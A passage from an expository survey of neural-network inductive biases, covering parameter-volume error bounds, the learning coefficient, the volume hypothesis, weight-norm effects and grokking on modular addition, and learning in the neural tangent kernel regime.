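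This also affected learning. With seven inputs and no weight decay, a sampling method that approximates Bayesian learning eventually learned parities of up to four bits. Its accuracy on parities of six and seven bits never rose above chance, even with 96 of the 128 possible inputs as training examples. Parity is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a very short program computes it, but this network represents it inefficiently. Ordinary networks have other building blocks, and how much this problem affects them is an open question. Claim B may also fail for very wide networks in the kernel regime.

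### An error bound from parameter volume

Real-valued parameters create a difficulty for this kind of argument, because the settings that match a given predictor exactly may have no volume at all. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, deals with this by allowing a small tolerance ε. For a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a region of parameter space, the bound is

total error over N predictions ≤ C(w, ε) + Nε + error of w

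All errors are in bits. Here w is any setting of the parameters, and "error of w" is the total error that this fixed setting would make on the same N predictions. C(w, ε) is −log₂ of the share of parameter space where the outputs match those of w on every possible input, to within ε in the logarithm of each probability. We can think of C as the number of bits needed to locate a good predictor in parameter space.

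For example, suppose a good predictor has C = 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001. Over 100,000 predictions, the learner's total error exceeds the predictor's by at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per prediction. Over 1,000 predictions, the limit is about one bit per prediction, which is a very weak guarantee for yes-or-no labels.

The usual theorems assume that all inputs come independently from one source. Bushnaq's bound doesn't need this assumption, so it still holds if, for example, a model trained on outdoor photographs of animals starts to receive indoor ones. In exchange, C counts only settings that agree with w on all possible inputs, which can make C large. The bound limits only the total error of a learner that keeps updating, so many errors could still occur just after the inputs change.

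The bound has the same form as the one for Solomonoff induction, with C in place of the length of a program. Bushnaq therefore asks whether a network's prior resembles a prior over bounded programs, meaning programs with fixed limits on memory and running time. (A speed prior, by contrast, gives less weight to slower programs.) This would require two conjectures to hold:

1. A learner that uses bounded programs predicts nearly as well as one that uses the network, apart from a fixed cost for describing the architecture.
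2. A learner that uses the network predicts nearly as well as one that uses bounded programs, again apart from a fixed cost.

Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to be true, because a program can simulate a network. The second is a version of claim B for bounded programs, and Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The only fact about neural networks used to derive the bound is that parameters map to functions. The bound therefore also applies to polynomials, and Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a prior over programs. The second conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a general computer, such as Transformers that write out their reasoning. Bushnaq tried to prove this but found it hard to stop unused parameters from interfering with the simulated program.

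### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as we demand greater accuracy. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, leaving aside slower-changing factors,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. A solution with a small λ keeps more volume around it as ε shrinks.

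The two-weight model from the first section, which outputs w₁ + w₂ and should output 2, has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The settings with a loss below ε form a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the data instead determined both weights separately, with a loss of (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², the settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the strip's area by a factor of 10 and the disc's by a factor of 100. More generally, λ is half the number of parameters if the data determine every one of them, and it can be much smaller if some changes to the parameters don't change the function.

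The learning coefficient also determines how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against volume. With n training examples, a solution with an average loss of L has its weight multiplied by e^(−nL). As Bushnaq explains, the theory sets ε in proportion to 1/n, which multiplies the weight by a volume factor proportional to n^(−λ). Taking logarithms and ignoring constants, the learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

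nL + λ ln n

where L is in nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 nats per example lower than solution A's, but its λ is 50 higher. B wins only once 0.01n exceeds 50 ln n, at about 54,500 examples.

| Training examples (n) | B's advantage in fit (0.01n) | B's disadvantage in volume (50 ln n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
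| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | A |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 610 | B |

Because these quantities are logarithms, the preference is very strong on either side of the crossing point. At 10,000 examples, A has about e³⁶¹ times as much weight as B. More data can lead a Bayesian learner to switch from a simple approximation to a more complicated and more accurate solution. If A and B fit the data equally well, however, A's lead grows with every further example.

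### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

Bayesian learners weigh all parameter settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from a random start. The volume hypothesis connects the two by proposing that gradient descent finds settings that generalize well because, among the settings that fit the training data, they occupy far more volume than those that generalize badly. If this is correct, most of the useful bias comes from the architecture rather than the optimizer.

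Mingard, Valle-Pérez and coauthors supported this view in 2021 by comparing how often SGD found each function with how often random sampling would produce it among functions that fit the training data. They report that the two approximately matched across many data sets and architectures. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that the argument depends on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

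Even if the resulting functions match, gradient descent can't be finding them by random guessing. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew almost linearly with the target's complexity. With random guessing, it would have grown exponentially.

Chiang and coauthors proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, and later tests of it disagreed, as Pakman and colleagues recount. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fit the whole training set, and found that these networks generalized worse than networks trained by SGD. They attributed Chiang and coauthors' more favourable results to the choice of initialization and the way the loss was normalized. Peleg and Hein's method is so slow that they could use only two classes and up to 32 training examples. Yang and coauthors (2026) used more data and estimated volumes with techniques borrowed from molecular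 simulation. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss had test performance at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They estimated volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the possible weight settings. Each time the walk visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the algorithm penalizes that combination, which makes further visits to it less likely. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how much volume each one has. The longest run took 645 hours.

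The table gives test accuracies for their basic network. The third column shows the accuracy at which perfectly fitting networks fill the largest volume of parameter space, which is the accuracy random sampling would almost always produce.

| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all examples | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
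| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of full gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 points on Fashion-MNIST. A deeper and a wider network showed the same trend with some exceptions; on MNIST, for example, the deeper network's gap widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

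The results support a large role for volume. A typical network that fit 600 training examples recognized 75% of new digits without any gradient descent, compared with 10% for guessing. But gradient descent was at least five percentage points more accurate in every network tested with 600 examples, and measuring the gap in percentage points can make it appear to close faster than it does. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These experiments therefore don't establish that the difference would vanish with more data, and networks with two-valued weights may not be representative of ordinary ones.

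Pakman and colleagues also argue that volume is a consequence of simplicity bias and can't be the basic explanation. Whether a region of parameter space "generalizes well" depends on the true labels of new inputs. The architecture doesn't determine those labels, only which functions have large shares of parameter space. Those functions generalize well if the true function resembles them.

### Tasks that need complex functions

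The shares depend on small design choices such as the activation function. Teney and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks and found that ReLUs are critical to the simplicity bias of typical architectures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, where they searched for better activation functions. They represented the activation as a curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

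For image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to the GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. But when the networks had to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activations gave clearly higher accuracy, and the networks computed more complex functions.

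Other tasks also favoured more complexity. On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, networks using a single activation learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. Small tabular data sets and modular arithmetic often require the output to change a lot when the input changes slightly, and ReLU networks tend not to learn functions that do this.

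Teney and colleagues also perturbed the weights of trained networks at random. On one of the tabular data sets, perturbing their most accurate network produced much more complex functions than perturbing the less accurate ones, so the new activations had made complex functions more common in that part of parameter space. This supports the view that the architecture contributes much of the simplicity bias. It also shows that the fourth premise of the efficiency argument, that the functions people want tend to be ones a network can represent efficiently, doesn't hold for all tasks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs suit image classification so well because researchers chose them by trial and error, largely on vision tasks.

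Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. This objection applies directly to the prior over functions. The classical capacity guarantees, by contrast, would apply unchanged to a small class made up entirely of complicated functions, as they point out.

The most promising reply uses a theorem by McAllester from a field called PAC-Bayes theory, which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to their network. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit the m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of these functions on new inputs, weighted by the prior, is at most

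(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m

If a learner assigns equal prior probability to all yes-or-no functions, each new label halves the number that fit, so the total prior probability of the functions that fit all m examples is P(S) = 2^(−m). The first term of the bound is then ln 2, or 69%, however many examples there are, which is already worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. If the fitting functions have a total prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰ after 1,000 examples, the bound is about 2.5% for δ = 0.05.

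This theorem connects parameter volume to accuracy, but it holds for any prior we fix before seeing the data, including one that favours complicated functions. The guarantee is good only if the prior suits the labels, so a prior that favours simple functions helps only if the labels have simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that related bounds likewise depend on an assumption about the learning problem. For a given data set, we can check the assumption by estimating P(S), or by compressing the labels as Goldblum and colleagues did.

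It is harder to explain why so many data sets meet the assumption. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the idea that the world is simple, but find it too sweeping to explain much. Alternatively, people may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The explanation may also differ between fields, which would fit Teney and colleagues' finding that the best level of complexity depends on the task.

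## Small weights: memorized answers and general rules

Parameter volume describes random draws of weights, but gradient descent doesn't simply draw weights at random. Weight norm is more directly tied to training, because weight decay penalizes it and gradient descent can favour small weights even without a penalty. In experiments on modular arithmetic, the pressure toward small weights can make a network replace memorized answers with a general rule, or a general rule with memorized answers.

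### Two ways training favours small weights

The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ, in addition to the usual correction. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves in about 700 steps. If two settings fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller norm has the lower total.

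Gradient descent can also favour small weights without this penalty. The two-weight model in the first section ended at the fitting pair with the smallest norm, but it used a squared loss, which reaches zero at finite weights. Classifiers usually use a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. For a linear classifier w·x with labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. If some w classifies every example correctly, doubling w doubles every u and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit.

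The direction of w nevertheless settles down, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It tends to the direction of the w that solves

minimize ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin of a classifier is its smallest u on the training set, so this is the smallest-norm classifier with a margin of 1. Suppose the only training example is x = (3, 4), with the label +1. The weights (1/3, 0), (0, 1/4) and (0.12, 0.16) all give a margin of 1, and their norms are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If we scale all three to a norm of 1, their margins become 3, 4 and 5. Dividing the weights by m turns a classifier with norm R and margin m into one with norm R/m and margin 1. Minimizing the norm for a given margin therefore gives the same direction as maximizing the margin for a given norm, which is why researchers call this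 a maximum-margin bias.

Gradient descent finds this direction because the logistic loss is close to e^(−u) when u is large. An example with u = 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence on the gradient as a similar example with u = 20. Late in training, the examples with the smallest u determine almost every step, and each step raises their u. The distance to the final direction usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is one reason training can keep improving a classifier that already makes no training errors. They also warn that other optimizers, such as Adam, have different biases.

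### The same functions at different prices

Two architectures with the same expressivity can differ in the smallest weight norm they need to compute a given function. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2024) isolated this effect in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*. They took a network with one hidden ReLU layer and replaced its first weight matrix W with a product such as W₂W₁, with no activation function in between. The product is itself a matrix, so the new network can compute the same set of functions, but its norm counts the entries of W₁ and W₂ instead of those of W.

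Suppose matrix A responds to a single direction in the input, with strength 5, and matrix B responds to two perpendicular directions, with strengths 3 and 4. Both have a squared norm of 25. If we instead write each matrix as a product of two factors, the factors' total squared norm is smallest when both factors have strength √s for each direction of strength s. Each direction then adds s + s = 2s to the total, so the minimum is 10 for A and 14 for B.

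With the extra layer, functions that vary along few directions therefore need smaller weights relative to other functions, and Parkinson and colleagues show that further linear layers strengthen the effect. In their experiments, networks with added linear layers and weight decay learned functions that were nearly constant in most directions, and they predicted new data better when the true function had that structure. But a small norm doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the right function. They cite a proof by Ardeshir and coauthors that minimizing the norm of a two-layer ReLU network is a poor way to learn parity, even though parity varies along only one direction, the sum of its inputs.

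### Grokking on addition modulo 113

In grokking, a network fits its training data, performs badly on new data for thousands of further steps, and then improves rapidly. Power and coauthors discovered it on small algorithmic tasks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer Transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got every training answer right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

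The final network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa on a circle. It does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these into the coordinates of the angle w(a + b), using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
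3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The output layer adds up these cosines for several values of k. The total is the score, or logit, of answer c.

Adding 113 to a number turns it through exactly k full circles, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 land on the same point. When c is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A single value of k wouldn't separate the answers well, because with k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

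These cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. The loss fell by 70% when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the logits, and rose significantly when they deleted any one of the five frequencies.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data with those frequencies removed.

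| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls without help from the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The network relies more and more on the rule; the weight norm falls; test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Memorized answers disappear; the weight norm drops sharply; test loss falls |

The network had thus built most of the rule before its test accuracy improved. Accuracy rose suddenly when the network removed the memorized answers, whose outputs had interfered with the rule on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularization. Some grokked with dropout, which switches off random units during training, in place of weight decay, but none did with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights.

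### Confidence per unit of norm

A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its cross-entropy loss by raising the logits of the correct answers, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit's efficiency as how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. Suppose a circuit that memorizes the answers needs twice the norm of a circuit that implements the general rule to produce the same logits. Shifting norm from the memorizing circuit to the general one then raises confidence without increasing the total norm, so training can keep lowering the total loss long after the network gets every training answer right.

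On this account, grokking needs a circuit that generalizes and one that does not, and the one that generalizes must be both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. In the simulation, test loss fell later than training loss, as it does in grokking. Test loss never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it fell along with training loss when they made both circuits equally quick to learn.

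The general circuit should be more efficient only if there is enough data. A rule that already predicts a new training example correctly doesn't have to change, so its norm stays the same however many examples we add. A memorizing circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs a larger norm to reach the same confidence. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they can only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric rule. For a given logit, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the others stayed flat. Results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the rule.

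If one cost grows and the other doesn't, they must cross at some critical dataset size, provided the task has enough possible examples. Below this size, memorizing is cheaper. This leads to two predictions that nobody had previously reported:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets. Below a fairly sharp threshold, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As they had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved the threshold. They also found ungrokking on other modular and symmetric-group tasks.
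- **Partial grokking**, which they call semi-grokking. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalized fully.

Ungrokking is the more informative result for the efficiency hypothesis because a general preference for true or simple functions wouldn't predict it. The network already computes the correct function, and every example in the reduced training set fits that function. Training still replaces the general rule with memorized answers once those need smaller weights.

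However, the critical size can vary for the same task. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but ungrokking networks ended at 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits gradient descent finds. An earlier result by Nanda and colleagues doesn't fit the efficiency explanation neatly either. On addition modulo 53, their networks never generalized with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. If the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient, the weaker setting must only have made generalization too slow to appear during training.

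Another approach considers a spectrum of small circuits instead of two competing ones. Each circuit has a complexity, in bits, and an amount by which it reduces the error. The ratio of complexity to error reduction is a version of the learning coefficient from the previous section, and a low ratio means high efficiency. A memorized sum has low complexity but helps with only one input, while a frequency of the trigonometric rule is more complex but helps with every input. Training tends to pick up low-complexity circuits first, while gradually adding noise to a trained network removes the least efficient circuits first. Memorized answers should therefore appear early in training and disappear first when noise is added, and measurements on modular addition agree. This account is approximate because circuits can depend on each other, and, as parity shows, complexity and efficiency alone aren't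 enough to predict training time.

### Grokking as late feature learning

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory relies on weight decay and that grokking sometimes occurs without it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) based a rival explanation on such cases in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that the network starts in the kernel regime, where its internal features barely change, and fits the training data with its initial features. It generalizes only later, when it learns features that suit the task.

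Their main counterexample is a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 while its weight norm was rising. It was trained with plain gradient descent, a squared loss and no weight decay. Circuit efficiency concerns norm per unit of output, so a rising norm doesn't by itself contradict it. But a squared loss gives the outputs fixed targets, so the extra norm can't be making the network more confident on examples it already fits.

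Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. A large α lets the network fit the labels with tiny changes to its weights, so training error disappears before the features have changed much. With a small α, the weights have to move a long way, and the network learns features from the start. Reducing α removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' Transformer, and on MNIST it did so without any change to the initial weights. Large initial weights have a similar effect to a large α, which would explain why earlier researchers linked them to grokking.

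The two explanations partly answer different questions. A slow start in the kernel regime explains why the network learns the rule late, and efficiency explains why it ends up with the rule instead of the memorized answers. Two theoretical papers combine these explanations. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and a small weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the kernel solution, followed by a slow drift towards solutions that still fit the training data but have smaller norm. Feature learning alone does not obviously explain ungrokking, since a network that already has good features would have to lose them.

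### Changing the norm directly

Most of this evidence comes from watching the norm fall as networks generalize, which doesn't show that the falling norm causes generalization. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalized when their norm had fallen to about 54.6, almost regardless of the amount of data. Truong and colleagues then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

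| Held norm, as a multiple of 54.6 | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every one of these norms, so grokking does not require the norm to fall to a particular threshold, or to fall at all. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had suggested such a threshold after finding similar norms at the transition in five models. The result is compatible with circuit efficiency, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and a lower loss. But Truong and colleagues did not measure the two circuits, so their experiment tests what controls the delay, not why the general rule replaces the memorized answers.

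With cross-entropy loss, the weight norm affects the grokking delay mostly by changing the size of the logits. In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), Truong held the norm fixed and divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Raising the norm by 15% had made grokking about 3.4 times slower, and returning the logits to their original size undid 83% of that slowdown for one modulus and 89% for another. When a network is already very confident in its memorized answers, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, which leaves little gradient for learning a better solution. With a squared loss, the norm had about half as much effect, and that effect did not come through the logits.

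In extreme cases, the gradient disappears. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces some failures to grok without regularization to rounding errors. Once the correct logit is far above the others, the computer rounds their contribution to zero and learning stops. Higher numerical precision or a more stable formula for the loss let models grok without weight decay in settings where they previously had not. In these cases, weight decay had been necessary partly because it kept the logits small enough to avoid these rounding errors.

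Other tests suggest that the norm only partly explains the timing. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay. The length of the delay was predicted by how fast the norm fell, but not by its size at memorization. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes networks that combine the norm of one training run with the weight direction of another. Their delay depended only weakly on the norm. Truong and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared in a Transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the internal signals so that the size of most weights doesn't affect the output. Most large language models use similar normalization, so their total weight norm may be a poor measure of efficiency.

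None of these accounts fully explains why networks learn the rule when nothing penalizes the norm. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has an implicit bias with the same effect as weight decay. The maximum-margin result is one candidate for this bias, but it applies to logistic and cross-entropy losses, and Kumar and colleagues' network used a squared loss. Another candidate is the noise from small batches. In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) show that this noise tends to push SGD away from solutions that store each example in a separate unit and towards solutions in which many examples share features. But networks can still grok when trained with plain gradient descent on the full training set, which has no such noise.

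## The kernel regime: learning with fixed features

In the kernel regime, training moves each weight so little that the network's internal features barely change from initialization. In Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking, a network first fits its training data in this regime. Theorists study the regime because they can calculate what a network will learn in it and how many examples it will need. It also provides a clear case of a function class that can express a function but needs an enormous number of examples to learn it.

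### Gradients as features

If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, calculus gives a simple approximation to the network's output for an input x:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists, for each weight, how fast the output for x changes as that weight changes. Once we draw θ₀, the list for each input is fixed, so we can treat its entries as features of that input. A network with a million weights turns each photograph into a million features, and training only changes how much each feature counts. The approximate model is linear in the weights, although the features can depend on x in complicated ways.

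Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe training through the similarity between two inputs' features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). Suppose the output for a training example x′ is too low by e. With a squared loss and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on that example changes the weights by ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), which changes the output for any other input x by ηeK(x, x′). If the learning rate is 0.1, the error is 2 and the kernel value is 0.5, the output for x rises by 0.1. If the kernel value is zero, the output for x doesn't change.

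With a squared loss and small steps, a linearized network whose initial output is zero learns the same function as kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and sets the coefficients so that the predictions match the labels. As in the two-weight model of the first section, gradient descent reaches the solution that fits the data with the smallest total change to the parameters.

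### Why wide networks keep their features

The approximation is useful only if it survives training. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) × (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x))

The weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1. A sum of m random terms that average zero has a typical size of √m, so the factor 1/√m stops the initial output from growing with the width.

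Suppose there are 10,000 units, each σ(w·x) is about 1, and we need to raise the output by 1. If we raise every a by 0.01, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and dividing by √10,000 = 100 gives the required 1. This changes each output weight by about 1% of its initial size. The features depend on the weights, so they hardly change either. With a million units, a change of 0.1% would be enough.

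Jacot and colleagues proved that this happens in fully connected networks of any depth under the same scaling. As the hidden layers grow, the kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the initial weights, and it stays there throughout training. Each hidden unit's activity changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined change still matters, so the lower layers contribute to learning. In one of their tests, the kernel grew visibly within 200 steps in a network with 500 units per layer but stayed almost fixed in one with 10,000.

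### The scale of the output decides the regime

Making a network very wide can put it in this regime. So can multiplying its output by a large constant α, as Kumar and colleagues did in their grokking experiments. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that scaling the output has this effect on almost any model whose output starts near zero, and they called the result lazy training.

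A model with a single weight illustrates this. Its output is α(w² − 1), and the target is 2. The weight starts at w = 1, where the output is zero. The model's only feature is the derivative of its output, 2αw, which is proportional to w.

- With α = 1, the weight has to reach √3 ≈ 1.73, so the feature grows by 73%.
- With α = 100, the weight has to reach √1.02 ≈ 1.01, so the feature grows by 1%.

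The second model starts at w = 1 and can compute the same outputs as the first, but it is nearly linear over the whole distance w has to move.

The same goes for large initial weights: in a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, tripling every weight multiplies the output by nine, so it acts like raising α by a factor of nine. (This assumes that the initial output stays near zero, which Chizat and colleagues arranged by pairing each unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.)

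Parameterization also affects whether the features stay fixed. If we divide the output of the 10,000-unit network by m instead of √m, raising the output by 1 requires every output weight a to change by about 1, which is as large as the weight itself. The features then change during training no matter how wide the network is. Both versions can express the same functions, because we can undo either factor by rescaling the output weights. But their outputs respond differently to changes in the parameters, and expressivity doesn't capture that difference.

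### Learning one component at a time

To find out what a kernel learns, we split the target function into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which the kernel treats separately. The kernel only rescales an eigenfunction φ, so averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λφ(x), where the number λ is the eigenvalue. We can write any target the kernel can express as a sum of eigenfunctions, each multiplied by a coefficient.

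The eigenvalue determines how many training steps a component needs. In a linearized network with a squared loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for a batch of 512 handwritten MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error therefore halves every 15 units of time along the first eigenfunction, which is nearly constant across the digits, and about every 640 and 890 units along the second and third.

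The eigenvalue also determines how many examples a component needs. An early work in this line, *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), split the error on new inputs into a contribution from each eigenfunction. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, then derived a formula for any kernel and any source of data. On average, after n examples, the learned function contains this share of component i:

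share learned = nλᵢ / (nλᵢ + κ)

The number κ is the same for every component and falls as n grows. The kernel has learned half of a component when n = κ/λᵢ and nearly all of it when n is much larger, so components with smaller eigenvalues need more examples.

In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) found that when the kernel fits the training data exactly, the shares add up to n, the number of training examples, and this determines κ. They call each eigenfunction's share its learnability, so each new example adds one unit of learnability, divided among all the eigenfunctions.

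For instance, suppose a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.05 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.0005. With 100 examples, κ is 0.5, and the model learns about 91% of each of the first 10 components and 9% of each of the others. These fractions add up to the number of examples, since 10 × 0.909 + 1,000 × 0.0909 ≈ 100. If one eigenvalue were raised, the model would learn more of that component and less of the rest.

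The rule that shares add up to n is an exact theorem for any complete set of orthogonal (mutually uncorrelated) functions. Simon and colleagues describe it as a stronger relative of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it averages over a modest list of functions instead of all possible ones. The formula for the individual shares relies on approximations from statistical physics, which both groups checked against experiments. When the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) gives the approximation that a kernel trained on n examples learns the n components with the largest eigenvalues.

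### Smooth functions come first

For common kernels, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues vary slowly. On a circle, the eigenfunctions of a kernel that depends only on the angle between two points are sine and cosine waves, and the low-frequency waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. A network in the kernel regime therefore tends to learn the broad shape of a target before the fine detail, both over the course of training and as the number of examples grows. Researchers call this spectral bias. It is a simplicity bias in which the "simple" functions are the ones with large eigenvalues, and the architecture and the inputs determine which functions have them.

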